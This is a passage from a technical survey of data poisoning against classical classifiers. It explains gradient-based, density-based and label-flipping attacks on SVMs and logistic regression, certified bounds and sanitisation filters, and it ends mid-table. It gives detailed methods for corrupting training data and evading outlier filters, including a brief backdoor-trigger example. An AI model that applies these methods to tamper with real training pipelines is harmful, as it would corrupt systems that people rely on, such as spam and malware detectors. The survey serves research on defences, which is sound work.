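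These were single runs, one for each pair of digits. Biggio and colleagues also repeated the attack on random training sets with increasing numbers of poisoned images. On average, the error grew steadily with the share of poisoned images, but it varied widely between runs, which they attributed to the small samples. With 100 images in 784 dimensions, the choice of training images alone can change the error a lot.

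The attacker knew the full training set and also chose the label of the added point, whereas in a spam filter the users decide what to label as spam. The attack was also easier to carry out on images, because any set of pixel values is an image, while a computed list of word frequencies need not match any email that a person could write. Biggio and colleagues named both control over labels and the construction of a matching email as open problems.

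In their 2014 chapter, Biggio and colleagues kept the assumption that the attacker has full knowledge, so that they could compute the maximum error rate an attacker can cause. They left tests with surrogate data to future work. Their method can underestimate this maximum, because gradient ascent finds only a local maximum of the validation loss and the attack optimises multiple points one after another.

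### Moving the whole training set towards a target

Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, extended the approach from SVMs to a broad family of convex learners. Their attacker can edit the existing data and minimises the attacker's risk (such as the squared distance between the learned weights and target weights w*) plus the effort (such as the total squared change to the features).

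Bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, so Mei and Zhu also settled for gradient descent. They replaced the inner training problem with its optimality conditions, a set of equations F(D, θ) = 0 that hold when θ is the model learned from D. If the data change slightly, θ must change so that F stays at zero. By the implicit function theorem,

∂θ/∂D = −(∂F/∂θ)⁻¹ (∂F/∂D).

For logistic regression, F is the gradient of the training objective and ∂F/∂θ is the objective's matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian. Applying the same reasoning to the SVM's margin support vectors gives the linear system in the 2012 attack. The method needs a convex learner and data that can change continuously.

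Their SVM experiment used 1,600 wines, each with 11 measured features and a quality label. The hypothetical attacker wanted it to seem that only alcohol content mattered to quality. The optimised attack reached the target weights with an effort of 370, compared with 515 for a simpler method that moved each wine to the nearest point where the target classifier had no hinge loss. In a second experiment, the attacker made a logistic regression spam filter ignore the word "credit" with an effort of 232, compared with 390 for deleting the word from the data.

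These attacks are efficient compared with the alternatives, but they still require large changes to the data. By Mei and Zhu's definition, an effort of 370 means a total squared change of 7,400, or about 4.6 per wine, in units where every feature has a standard deviation of 1. An SVM can change in response to such extensive edits without violating any reasonable expectation of stability.

A third experiment shows that the best attack depends on how effort is defined. Mei and Zhu used the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. An ordinary regression line through the 101 values falls by 0.1 days per year, and the attacker wanted to make it flat. The best attack changed every year's value slightly when effort was the sum of squared changes, but only the final year's value when effort was the sum of absolute changes. By the formula for a regression slope,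 that value has to rise by about 170 days, which any analyst would notice. This regression had no regulariser, but Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, report that a gradient attack by Xiao and colleagues in 2015 severely compromised LASSO and ridge regression used to select features for detecting PDF malware.

### Running the training backwards

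The inverse-Hessian formula becomes impractical for large models because, for p parameters, computing and inverting the Hessian takes time proportional to p³ and memory proportional to p². The formula also assumes that the gradient is zero, so the victim's training must have converged precisely, which neural networks rarely do.

Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, avoided both problems by replacing the inner optimisation with a fixed number T of gradient descent steps. The attacker trains the model for T steps, measures the validation loss, then works back through the steps and adds up how much the poisoned point influenced each one. This would normally require storing the weights from every step, but back-gradient optimisation recovers them by running the updates in reverse, adding back the gradient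 that each step subtracted. The running time grows linearly with T, and between 60 and 200 steps were enough in most of their experiments.

They tested the method on Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails, using 100 emails for training. When poison made up 15% of the training data, the error of two linear classifiers, logistic regression and Adaline (which minimises the squared error), rose to as much as 30%. The error of a small neural network reached 25%. On a ransomware detection task, the neural network was about as vulnerable as the linear models.

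These experiments also relaxed one part of the full-knowledge assumption, that the attacker knows the victim's learning method. Poison that Muñoz-González and colleagues optimised against one linear classifier did almost as much damage to the other, so an attacker may not need to know which linear method the victim uses. The same poison did less damage to the neural network, and poison made for the network had much less effect on the linear classifiers. The attacker still knew the training set throughout.

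In another experiment, they inserted 10 poisoned images into a training set of 1,000 images of the digits 1, 5 and 6, so the poison was again about 1% of the data. The error of logistic regression rose from 2% to 4.3%, compared with 2.1% for random label flips. That is a substantial increase, but far smaller than the 2012 jump to 15–20% with one poisoned image in a hundred. The comparison is rough because the learner and the task were different, but it suggests that the most famous error rates are high in large part because the training sets were tiny.

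Attacks with larger budgets or narrower goals had more effect. With all ten digits and 1,000 training images, a poison fraction of just under 6% almost doubled the error of logistic regression. When the attacker only wanted 8s to be classified as 3s, a fraction under 4% raised the error on 8s from about 20% to 50% and left most other digits unaffected. Against a convolutional network with more than 450,000 parameters, however, 10 poisoned images in 1,000 made no significant difference.

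### Attacks without retraining

All these methods train the victim's model repeatedly. In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) asked whether poisoning a linear classifier justifies that much computation. Their alternative places poisoning points where examples of one class are most common and gives them the other class's label, without using the classifier at all.

The attacker estimates the density of the target class from a sample of clean data, by putting a Gaussian bump on each example and adding up the bumps. He then moves the poisoned point toward higher density. To have fewer values to adjust, he can build each point as a weighted combination of a few real examples and change only the weights. About 15 weights were enough for MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels each, and 30 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each. The attacker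 needs neither the victim's training set nor the model's parameters.

On artificial data in two dimensions, the two approaches place the poison in different spots. The bilevel objective is highest in a far corner of the permitted region, but the density method places the point in the middle of a class. A point in the middle can still do harm because, in the dual, the contributions of a poisoned example and a legitimate one to the weight vector cancel exactly if the two have the same inputs, opposite labels and α = C.

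Cinà and colleagues compared the methods on two pairs of digits with 400 training images and two pairs of CIFAR-10 classes with 300, averaging over five runs. On linear SVMs, with poison making up as much as 20% of the data, the density method did about as much damage as the 2012 attack at C = 1, and sometimes more at C = 100. The density method took 11 seconds to produce 100 poisoned images of 4s and 0s at C = 1, while the 2012 attack took 123. For logistic regression on photographs of frogs and ships, it produced 75 images in 9 seconds, while the gradient attack took more than four and a half hours.

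This result shows that the attacker's knowledge of the training set, which looked like the least realistic assumption in 2012, matters little when the budget is large. It also implies that the gradient attack missed better solutions wherever a method that uses no information about the classifier does more damage. The comparison doesn't settle whether precise optimisation matters more for a budget of one or two points, where the 2012 attack was most striking.

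### How close do attacks come to the worst case?

Costa and colleagues tried to find the most damaging attack and prove that no other attack does more damage. They attack logistic regression with a squared-norm penalty that also covers the offset, so the stability argument from the previous section applies. The attacker inserts a fixed number of points with fixed labels, half from each class, and chooses their features between 0 and 1 to maximise the logistic loss on the clean training data.

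Like Mei and Zhu, they replace training with the condition that its gradient is zero. The resulting problem has a single level but is hard to solve globally, because the condition contains a sigmoid, σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^−θ), for every training example. Costa and colleagues substitute a new variable a between 0 and 1 for each σ(θ) and use the inequality

log(1 + e^θ) + a log a + (1 − a) log(1 − a) − aθ ≥ 0,

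which is an equality only if a = σ(θ). None of these expressions can be negative, so requiring their sum to be at most zero forces every a to take the right value. Thanks to the zero-gradient condition, this requirement simplifies to one convex inequality. A second substitution, h = ax for each poisoned point x, makes the zero-gradient condition linear. The only non-convex parts left are products of two variables with known limits. A global solver can handle these by dividing the ranges of the variables into smaller and smaller pieces and computing a ceiling on the attacker's objective in each piece.

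They first measured damage with a local solver, which finds good attacks without proving them optimal. They used eight data sets, trained on 30% of each, and averaged the results over five random splits. The poisoning budget ranged from 5% to 20% of the number of clean training examples.

| Data set | Task | Clean training examples (approx.) | Drop in accuracy at 5%, in points | Drop in accuracy at 20%, in points |
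|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | breast cancer diagnosis | 205 | 1.4 | 9.9 |
| Smarket | direction of the stock market | 375 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| fgl | forensic glass identification | 64 | 1.5 | 17.1 |
| College | classifying universities | 233 | 14.4 | 18.5 |
| OJ | choice of orange juice brand | 321 | 3.5 | 9.3 |
| Banknote | counterfeit detection | 412 | 13.2 | 28.7 |
| Ionosphere | radar signals | 105 | 2.7 | 9.9 |
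| Spambase | spam filtering | 1,380 | 26.0 | 26.7 |

The same budget reduced accuracy by 1.4 points on one data set and by 26 on another. There was little accuracy to lose on Smarket, since the clean model was right only 51% of the time. On Spambase, accuracy understates the damage at budgets of 10% and above, where the filter's predictions had almost no correlation with the true labels.

Costa and colleagues set their penalty to the equivalent of C = 0.5 in the notation used here for every data set. On Banknote, which has five columns including the constant, the stability bound then allows 20 inserted points to move a decision value by up to 50, so it does not rule out damage on this scale. The permitted poison may also be unrealistic. In Spambase, most features are the percentages of an email's words or characters that match a particular item, and the rules allow a poisoned email with every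 feature at its maximum at once, which is impossible in a real email. Costa and colleagues accept that some of their points may be physically impossible. They suggest that unusual combinations of features may explain part of the damage, but they did not test this.

Costa and colleagues ran four versions of the global method on every data set and budget, but none of the 128 runs finished within its one-hour limit, so none proved an attack optimal. The new formulation did lower the upper bound on the loss in every case. For Biopsy at a 5% budget, the best attack found has a loss of about 46 and the upper bound is about 74, so the true worst case could be up to 62% higher than the attack found. For Spambase at 5%, the figures are 913 and 967, a gap of only 6%. These bounds apply to the logistic loss on the training data and don't translate directly into error rates. On Spambase, for example,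 the loss kept rising as the budget grew from 5% to 20%, while accuracy barely changed.

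## How much damage do flipped labels do?

Labels are often easier to tamper with than inputs. Attackers can send false reports to spam filters or sign up to crowdsourcing platforms, where companies pay anonymous workers to label data. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015) mentions PDFRate, an online detector of PDF malware that asks users to validate its decisions. The damage depends heavily on which labels change. Random flips often lower an SVM's accuracy by only a few percentage points, while the same number of well-chosen flips can make some SVMs no more accurate than guessing.

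### Why some flips matter more than others

A linear SVM with C = 0.1 has 21 training points: ten positive examples at (1, 0), ten negative ones at (−1, 0), and one positive example at (4, 4). Training gives w = (1, 0) and b = 0. The point at (4, 4) has a decision value of 4, so its hinge loss and α are both 0.

Suppose an attacker flips the label of one of the points at (1, 0). Its loss under the old boundary becomes 2 and its α rises to C. But retraining doesn't move the boundary, because the α values of the other points rise slightly and cancel the flipped point's effect.

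Flipping the label of the point at (4, 4) raises its loss from 0 to 5 and its α from 0 to 0.1, so it now contributes αyx = (−0.4, −0.4) to the weight vector. The other 20 points can offset the change in the first coordinate if their total α rises from 1 to 1.4, but they can't offset the change in the second because their second coordinates are all zero. The new weight vector is (1, −0.4), and the boundary tilts by 22 degrees. The decision value of a positive test point at (1, 3) falls from 1 to −0.2, so the point is now misclassified. With the new boundary, the flipped point still has a loss of 3.4, which keeps its α at C.

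Once a point violates the margin, the hinge loss has the same slope at any distance, so α is C whether the loss is 0.5 or 500. A distant point still does more harm, because its pull on the boundary is C times the length of its feature vector, and because the boundary has to move a long way before that pull weakens.

The damage also depends on the flipped point's direction. A flipped point at (4, 0) would also have a loss of 5, but the other 20 points could cancel its entire pull. They could cancel two such flips but not three, because the α values of the positive examples would then have to exceed C.

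None of this violates the stability bound. The weight vector moved by 0.4, which is less than the limit for replacing one example, 2Cκ, or about 1.1.

The same compensation occurs in real data. With 2,000 images from two classes of Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, adding 200 images with flipped labels raised the average number of clean images that were support vectors from 121 to 512 for a linear SVM and from 176 to 642 for an SVM with a polynomial kernel. The attack used a simple flipping rule and no optimisation. The increase shows how many more clean images the solution depends on, not how many more errors the SVM makes.

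### Ways to choose the labels

Finding the most damaging set of flips is NP-hard. In *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012) tried to find the best 20 flips among 300 examples by checking all of the roughly 7 × 10³⁰ combinations. They stopped the program after a month on a 12-core workstation. Practical attacks therefore use approximations.

Three simple rules serve as baselines. Random flips resemble ordinary labelling mistakes. Nearest-first flips change the labels closest to the boundary, as a careless labeller might on difficult cases. Furthest-first flips change the labels furthest from the boundary, which usually belong to the most obvious cases. The last two rules require training only one SVM, and random flips require none.

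*Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011) introduced an early label-flipping attack designed for SVMs. The attack tends to flip points that the clean SVM classifies confidently, since these are likely to become support vectors after a flip. It also draws a random boundary and favours points on the side that matches their original labels, so that the flips pull the trained boundary in a common direction. The attacker repeats this many times, trains an SVM on each candidate set and keeps the set with the highest test error. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues later changed the last step to keep the set that rotates the boundary most, and called the result alfa-tilt.

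Xiao, Xiao and Eckert turned the search into an optimisation problem called ALFA. For a set of tainted labels S′, the attacker minimises

(objective of the new SVM on S′) − (objective of the clean SVM on S′).

The first term favours labels that a new SVM can fit well, and the second favours labels that strongly contradict the clean SVM's predictions. Together they select wrong labels that the new SVM will learn as a pattern. This removes the conflict in the bilevel problem, because training also minimises the first term. However, the attacker no longer directly maximises the error on clean data.

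ALFA allows fractional flips and alternates between two steps. The first trains an SVM on the current mixture of original and flipped labels, using a quadratic programme. The second holds that SVM fixed and uses a linear programme to choose the flips that lower the objective most. ALFA starts as if the new SVM will fit every label perfectly, so it first selects the correctly classified points furthest from the boundary. Later rounds adjust this selection to account for retraining. ALFA usually took 5 to 10 rounds, and about 3 seconds for 300 examples.

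Xiao, Biggio and colleagues added two methods that maximise the SVM's objective with its hinge loss measured on the original labels:

- The relaxed method, alfa-cr, treats labels as real numbers and follows a gradient. It uses the same equations for the margin support vectors as the 2012 attack on features, updates the SVM after each step, and gradually converts the largest changes into whole flips.
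- The correlated-cluster method starts from random single flips and grows them into groups, keeping the changes that raise the error most. It can discover flips that do little harm alone but much together. Each trial requires another SVM, so this method took far longer than the others.

All these attacks assume that the attacker knows the training data and the learner's settings.

### Random and chosen flips compared

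Xiao, Biggio and colleagues first compared the methods on two artificial data sets in the plane, one with a straight boundary between the classes and one with a parabolic boundary. They flipped 20 of 200 training labels, used C = 1 and measured errors on 800 test points. The table gives the test error in per cent.

| Boundary in data | Kernel | No flips | Random | Nearest | Furthest | ALFA | Relaxed | Tilt | Clusters |
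|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| straight | linear | 2.3 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 8.0 | 5.1 | 10.0 |
| straight | Gaussian | 2.3 | 5.5 | 6.3 | 2.4 | 10.4 | 14.5 | 16.4 | 11.9 |
| parabolic | linear | 25.5 | 25.8 | 25.0 | 26.8 | 27.5 | 26.9 | 25.0 | 27.5 |
| parabolic | Gaussian | 2.5 | 5.9 | 6.0 | 2.9 | 14.6 | 13.1 | 8.6 | 21.8 |

The random flips are the most damaging of ten draws, so they overstate the effect of ordinary mistakes. They did more harm than ALFA to the linear SVM on the data with a straight boundary. The advantage of deliberate attacks over random flips is much clearer with a Gaussian kernel, where the most damaging attack caused about three to four times as much error as random flips. Unlike a straight boundary, which can only shift or tilt, a curved one can bend around a group of mislabelled points. This flexibility may also explain why furthest-first flips did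 almost nothing to the Gaussian SVMs.

Flipped labels can do this damage even though Christmann and Steinwart found that a bounded kernel makes SVMs robust. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues point out that a bounded kernel limits an attacker who moves inputs far away, but a label-flip attacker leaves the inputs where they are. The stability bound doesn't rule out this damage either. With a Gaussian kernel and C = 1, it allows 20 flips to shift a decision value by up to 40.

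The second comparison used five public data sets (dna, acoustic, ijcnn1, seismic and splice), with 500 training and 500 test examples from each. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues chose C and the kernel width by cross-validation and flipped up to 20% of the labels. At 20%, the four optimised attacks brought the error close to 50% in many cases, while the three simple rules barely reached 30%. The correlated-cluster method was strongest overall and raised the error to almost 50% on dna and seismic with a Gaussian kernel. ALFA and alfa-tilt achieved similar results on acoustic and ijcnn1 with much less computation. Furthest-first flips again worked fairly well against linear SVMs but poorly against Gaussian ones.

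Xiao, Xiao and Eckert had earlier measured how many flips it takes to bring the test error to 50%, the level of random guessing on their balanced test sets. They used ten data sets, C = 1 and 60 repetitions. With 200 training examples and a Gaussian kernel, ALFA had to flip between 2.2% and 22.3% of the labels, depending on the data set, and it needed fewer flips than any simple rule on all ten. Random flipping needed between 6.6% and 41.8%. The lowest figures come from covtype, a data set on forest cover, where the SVM already had an error of about 35% or more before any labels were flipped, so few flips were needed to reach 50%.

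The advantage of optimisation was less consistent against linear SVMs. ALFA needed to flip between 17.3% and 44.2% of the labels, and it did best alone on only four of the ten data sets. Furthest-first flips did best on another four, the two methods tied on one, and random flips did best on dna. An attacker facing a linear SVM can therefore often do nearly as well by mislabelling the most obvious examples.

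With C fixed, the stability limit for k flips is the same for any number of training examples. On the acoustic data, however, larger training sets gave more protection than this bound guarantees. To reach 50% error on a linear SVM, ALFA had to flip about 17 labels with 100 training examples, 35 with 200 and 52 with 300. With a Gaussian kernel, it took fewer flips, but the number rose proportionally faster, from about 3 to 14 to 23.

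A rough calculation helps explain the difference between random and chosen flips. The other examples can often cancel the part of each flipped point's pull that opposes the current weight vector. If what remains of the pulls from 20 flipped points is equally strong for each point and random in direction, the sum is typically about √20, or 4.5, times as long as one of them. If they all point the same way, the sum is 20 times as long.

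### A correction for random mistakes

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov also proposed a defence that changes the kernel matrix, which holds K(xᵢ, xⱼ) for every pair of training examples. They assume each label is flipped independently with probability μ. The dual problem contains the product yᵢyⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ). For two different examples, random flips multiply the average value of yᵢyⱼ by (1 − 2μ)², while the product of a label with itself is always 1. The corrected SVM therefore multiplies the off-diagonal kernel values by (1 − 2μ)² and leaves the diagonal unchanged.

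With μ = 0.1, the factor is 0.64. The diagonal then counts for relatively more, which penalizes large α values more heavily. The solution therefore spreads its weight over more examples, and each example becomes more likely to be a support vector. As a result, a small group of points cannot dominate the boundary as easily.

Random noise alone gives some reason for such a correction. *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) cites a proof by Manwani and Sastry that minimising the hinge loss is not robust to uniform label noise, where strict robustness means that the classifier has the same error probability with and without the noise. It also cites experiments by Zhang and Yang in which linear SVMs performed significantly worse with only 5% of labels flipped. By contrast, when Xiao, Xiao and Eckert flipped 20 of 100 labels at random on artificial data with a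 straight boundary, the error of a linear SVM rose only from 1.8% to 1.9%. ALFA raised it to 21.8% with the same number of flips. SVMs can therefore tolerate a lot of random noise on some data sets, but the hinge loss does not guarantee this in general.

The correction's main weakness is its assumption of independent errors, since an attacker chooses flips that work together. When Xiao, Xiao and Eckert attacked the corrected SVM, it resisted random flips, but ALFA still damaged it greatly.

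### Attacking an unknown learner

In *Efficient Label Contamination Attacks Against Black-Box Learning Models*, Zhao, An and colleagues (2017) considered an attacker who knows the training data but not the learning method. The attacker therefore chooses which labels to flip by attacking a substitute model.

They use projected gradient ascent to try to rotate the learned weight vector towards a target w*. To cause errors in general, the attacker trains w* on the data with every label reversed. He can instead train it on a few test inputs labelled with the predictions he wants. The gradient omits how the α values respond to a flip, so each step requires only retraining the classifier. This shortcut gives every reserve point a gradient of zero, even though flipping one can move the boundary, so the result probably depends a good deal on the random starting point. Zhao and colleagues kept the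 best of 50 runs.

In experiments, the method did significantly more damage to SVMs than ALFA or the best of 50 sets of random flips, and it scaled better to large data sets. On W8a, with 10,000 examples, flipping 30% of the labels reduced the SVM's accuracy from 90% to 30%.

Flips computed for linear models also transferred well to other models. On Spambase, with 30% of the labels changed, flips chosen against a linear SVM cut its accuracy to 45%, logistic regression's to 47% and a Gaussian SVM's to 55%. Flips chosen against the Gaussian SVM cut its accuracy to 54% but left the linear SVM at 83%. The gap was wider on the Skin data set, where flips chosen against the Gaussian SVM cut its accuracy to 38% but left the linear SVM at 94%. An attacker who doesn't know the model would therefore do better to choose flips against a linear one.

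These accuracies were measured on the training inputs with their original labels, which makes some of the results hard to interpret. A nearest-neighbour classifier scored about 70% under almost every attack, but a model that memorised the poisoned labels would score the same, because 70% of them are still correct. The figures are better evidence that attacks transfer between SVMs and logistic regression than that they reduce accuracy on new data. The attacks also flip 30% of the labels, far more than most outsiders could control.

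### Random flips with more data and more classes

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, tested purely random flips on all ten classes of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They trained models on 8,000 images, after replacing some of the labels with random wrong ones, and tested them on 2,000 clean images. One of the models was a random forest, which combined the predictions of 100 decision trees.

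| Data set | Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Drop at 5% flips, in points | Drop at 10% | Drop at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | linear SVM | 84.0 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| MNIST | logistic regression | 90.1 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 7.1 |
| MNIST | random forest | 94.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | linear SVM | 76.7 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | logistic regression | 83.0 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
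| Fashion-MNIST | random forest | 84.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The linear models lost between 2 and 7 points, far less than SVMs lost to the optimised attacks in the two-class experiments. Part of the difference may come from the number of classes. With 20% random flips and ten classes, an image of a 7 has the right label 80% of the time and any particular wrong label about 2% of the time. With two classes, all the flipped examples of a class get the same wrong label, so they push the model towards the same mistake.

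Khan and Abusaqer used a single random seed, so small differences in the table may be noise. For example, the linear SVM on Fashion-MNIST lost slightly less accuracy at 20% than at 10%. The difference between the linear models and the random forest is more consistent, since the forest never lost more than 0.8 points. But the forest was vulnerable to another kind of poisoning. When Khan and Abusaqer added a small white square to some training images and labelled them all as class 0, the forest assigned at least 99% of test images with the same square to that class.

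## How much damage remains possible when suspicious data are filtered out?

The most harmful poison often lies far from the legitimate data, so a defender can remove outliers before training, a defence known as data sanitisation. Testing a filter against known attacks can't show what a new attack would do. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) therefore calculated an approximate upper bound on the damage any attack could do for a given data set and filter.

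### Filtering by distance

Their filter combines two rules, both based on the centre of each class, which is the average of its inputs. The sphere rule removes every example that lies too far from the centre of the class on its label. If μ_y is the centre of class y, the rule keeps an example (x, y) only if

‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y.

The sphere rule treats all directions alike, although some matter more to the classifier than others. The slab rule considers only the line between the two centres. It keeps an example only if

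|(x − μ_y)·(μ_y − μ₋y)| ≤ s_y,

where μ₋y is the centre of the other class. The left-hand side is the example's distance from its own centre along the line, multiplied by the distance between the centres. The defender chooses the thresholds r and s, for example so that the filter removes 30% of the data.

Suppose the negative class has its centre at (−2, 0) and the positive class at (2, 0). The filter keeps a point if it is within 3 of its class centre and within 1 of that centre when measured along the line joining the two centres. A point at (−2, 0) labelled positive is 4 away from the positive centre, so the filter removes it. A point at (1.5, 2.9) labelled positive satisfies both rules, and enough copies of it could still tilt the boundary.

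Steinhardt and colleagues began with a filter that uses the true class centres. Real defenders do not know these centres, but if an attacker can do serious damage despite this filter, there is little reason to trust a realistic one.

### A ceiling for every attack

An attacker adds ηn points to n clean examples, and every added point must come from the permitted region, the set of points that pass the filter. Write θ for a model, L(θ) for its average hinge loss on the clean data and ℓ(θ; z) for its loss at a point z. In the derivation, Steinhardt and colleagues regularise the SVM by capping the length of its weight vector instead of penalising it. Training on the clean data and the poisoned points z₁, z₂, … then gives the model θ′ with the lowest total loss within the cap. For any other model θ within the cap,

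L(θ′) ≤ L(θ′) + (1/n) Σⱼ ℓ(θ′; zⱼ)

≤ L(θ) + (1/n) Σⱼ ℓ(θ; zⱼ)

≤ L(θ) + η · max ℓ(θ; z),

where the maximum covers all points z in the permitted region. The first line holds because the hinge loss is never negative. The second holds because θ′ has the lowest total loss, and the third replaces each poisoned point with the worst one the filter allows.

The last expression doesn't depend on what the attacker does, so every choice of θ gives a valid upper bound. For example, suppose some model has an average loss of 0.02 on the clean data and a loss of at most 2 anywhere in the permitted region. With 3% poison, the clean loss after training can't exceed 0.02 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.08. A misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the poisoned SVM misclassifies at most 8% of the clean training examples.

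The derivation swaps a maximisation and a minimisation. In the original problem, the attacker chooses the data and the learner then finds the best model for them. After the swap, the learner commits to a model and the attacker responds. Knowing the model before choosing the data can't worsen the attacker's result, so the ceiling remains valid. The swapped problem is also much easier to solve, because the worst attack against a fixed model is to add copies of the single permitted point with the highest loss. For a linear SVM, finding this point is a convex problem and doesn't require retraining.

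Steinhardt and colleagues look for a low ceiling by starting with zero weights and repeating two steps. They find the permitted point with the highest loss under the current model, then adjust the model to reduce its loss on the clean data and that point. They calculate the ceiling in each round and keep the lowest. After ηn rounds, the points they found also form a candidate attack.

This is a form of online learning, in which a model changes after each example in a series. An online learner's regret is its extra loss compared with the best single model for the whole series. Steinhardt and colleagues proved that the gap between the ceiling and the candidate attack's total loss divided by n is at most the average regret per round. For suitable algorithms, this average shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows, so with enough poisoned points the two quantities are nearly equal. But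 the total includes the loss on the poisoned points, so if the SVM fits those points poorly, the ceiling overstates the damage to the clean data.

This calculation only approximates a guarantee about test error, because it assumes that losses on the clean training data and the test data are similar, and that the filter doesn't remove clean examples that matter to the model. It also requires the clean data, which a defender under attack doesn't have. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend it for assessing defences at the design stage.

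### Images and text behind an ideal filter

The experiments used four data sets. MNIST 1–7 contains 13,007 training images of the digits 1 and 7. Dogfish has 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish, each represented by 2,048 features from a neural network. The Enron set has 4,137 emails to sort into spam and legitimate mail, and the IMDB set has 25,000 reviews to sort into positive and negative ones. Both text sets use word features, about 5,000 for Enron and almost 90,000 for IMDB.

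The two image datasets, MNIST 1–7 and Dogfish, were hard to poison. Even with 30% poison, the upper bound on the average loss stayed below 0.1, and the candidate attack came close to it. Steinhardt and colleagues reported a certified limit on the error rate of 7% for MNIST 1–7 and 10% for Dogfish. No attack they tried raised the test error above 4%. Of these attacks, ordinary label flips and gradient attacks like the one from 2012 did less damage than the candidate attack.

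The text datasets were much more vulnerable. On IMDB, 3% poisoned data raised the test error from 12% to 23%, even though the filter knew the true class centres. The worst possible attack could do more damage still, because the ceiling was far above what the candidate attack achieved on both text datasets. Word counts in a poisoned text must be whole numbers. Steinhardt and colleagues ignored this constraint when they computed the ceiling, which made the ceiling looser, and they could only approximate the best attack that met the constraint.

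They attribute the vulnerability of IMDB to its many irrelevant features, which enlarge the permitted region without moving the classes further apart. If an input has d independent features with a standard deviation of 1, its typical distance from its class centre is about √d. A sphere that keeps most legitimate points therefore needs a radius of roughly 10 for 100 features and 100 for 10,000. If the extra features are unrelated to the class, the distance between the centres stays the same. The slab rule limits movement along one line, but the attacker can still use the other directions.

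### Filters fitted to poisoned data

A real defender has to estimate the class centres from data that may already contain poison. The attacker can then use some of the poison to move the filter.

If each class makes up half of the clean data and the attacker adds 3% poison to one class, the poison is about 6% of that class. If all the poison lies at one point, it pulls the estimated centre about 6% of the way there. With 30% poison, the centre moves 37.5% of the way. The poison can also change the direction of the line between the centres, which rotates the slab. In the attack that Steinhardt and colleagues computed for MNIST 1–7, the rotated slab included points far outside the region that the original one allowed.

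With 30% poison, this attack raised the test error from 1% to 40% on MNIST 1–7 and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish. The filter that knew the true centres had a certified limit of 7% on MNIST 1–7. With up to 5% poison, the estimated centres moved so little that both data sets remained resistant, and the ceiling on the average loss for MNIST 1–7 was 0.12.

The guarantee is also weaker mathematically when the filter is fitted to the poisoned data. Against a fixed filter, an attacker can do the most damage to a given model by adding copies of one point. With a fitted filter, every poisoned point affects which others are allowed, so the attacker has to choose them together. Mixing two attacks that both pass the filter can produce one that fails, which breaks the proof that the candidate attack's damage matches the ceiling. Steinhardt and colleagues could still search for good attacks and approximate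 ceilings on two-class SVMs, but without a guarantee that the two are close.

### Five common filters

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested a wider range of realistic filters. Besides the sphere and slab rules, it included filters that remove points with a high training loss, points far from their nearest neighbours, and points that don't fit the main patterns of variation in the data. Each filter removed the most unusual 5% of each class. An attack counted as successful only if it raised the error no matter which of the five filters the defender used.

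With 3% poisoned data, the error of a linear SVM rose from 3% to 24% on Enron, from 12% to 29% on IMDB and from 1% to 8% on Dogfish, but barely changed on MNIST 1–7. The error of an SVM trained on all ten MNIST digits rose from 7.5% to at least 13.7% with each of the two filters tested. The IMDB figure is higher than the 23% reported in 2017, but the earlier filter used the true centres and tighter thresholds, so the comparison doesn't show how much the attacks improved.

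The filters failed mainly because they look for points that are unusual compared with the rest of the data. This works for independent errors, but an attacker can coordinate the poisoned points so that none looks unusual. The filters did stop older attacks that were not designed to evade them. The sphere rule was essential because it limits how far away a poisoned point can be, and the slab rule reduced the error by a few more percentage points. The filters based on nearest neighbours and patterns of variation added little.

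The attacker in these experiments knew both the clean training data and the test data. The filters were fully automatic, and a human reader might have noticed something wrong with the poisoned emails.

### The price of a chosen classifier

The same attacks did great damage on Enron and almost none on MNIST 1–7. Either the digits are harder to poison or researchers haven't yet found the right attack. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) provides a way to investigate this by calculating how many poisoned points an attacker needs to produce a particular classifier.

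Suya and colleagues study an attacker who picks a target model, such as one with a 10% error rate, and then adds points one at a time, retraining the SVM after each. Each new point is the one whose loss under the current model most exceeds its loss under the target. The researchers measure the distance between the two models by this largest excess. For a convex loss with suitable regularisation, they proved that after T additions the distance is at most of order (log T)/T for any target that some training set could produce. The bound is smaller if the target fits the clean data well, so such targets tend to need less poison.

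They also derived a minimum number of points, using reasoning similar to the stability proof. Let F be the SVM's objective on the clean data, θ* the target and θ any other model. If k added points make θ* the best model, it must have at least as low an objective as θ on the combined data. The points therefore have to make up for its disadvantage on the clean data. With C fixed, this requires

k ≥ [F(θ*) − F(θ)] / (C · max [ℓ(θ; z) − ℓ(θ*; z)]),

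where the maximum covers all points z that the attacker could add. The denominator is the most that one point can contribute. Suya and colleagues keep λ fixed instead, which adds a correction to the denominator. Every choice of θ gives a valid minimum, so they used the highest value they found during the attack.

The table shows their results for linear SVMs without a filter. The minimum applies to the classifier that the attack actually produced.

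| Data set | Test error after the attack (%) | Points added | Share of clean training data (%) | Proven minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
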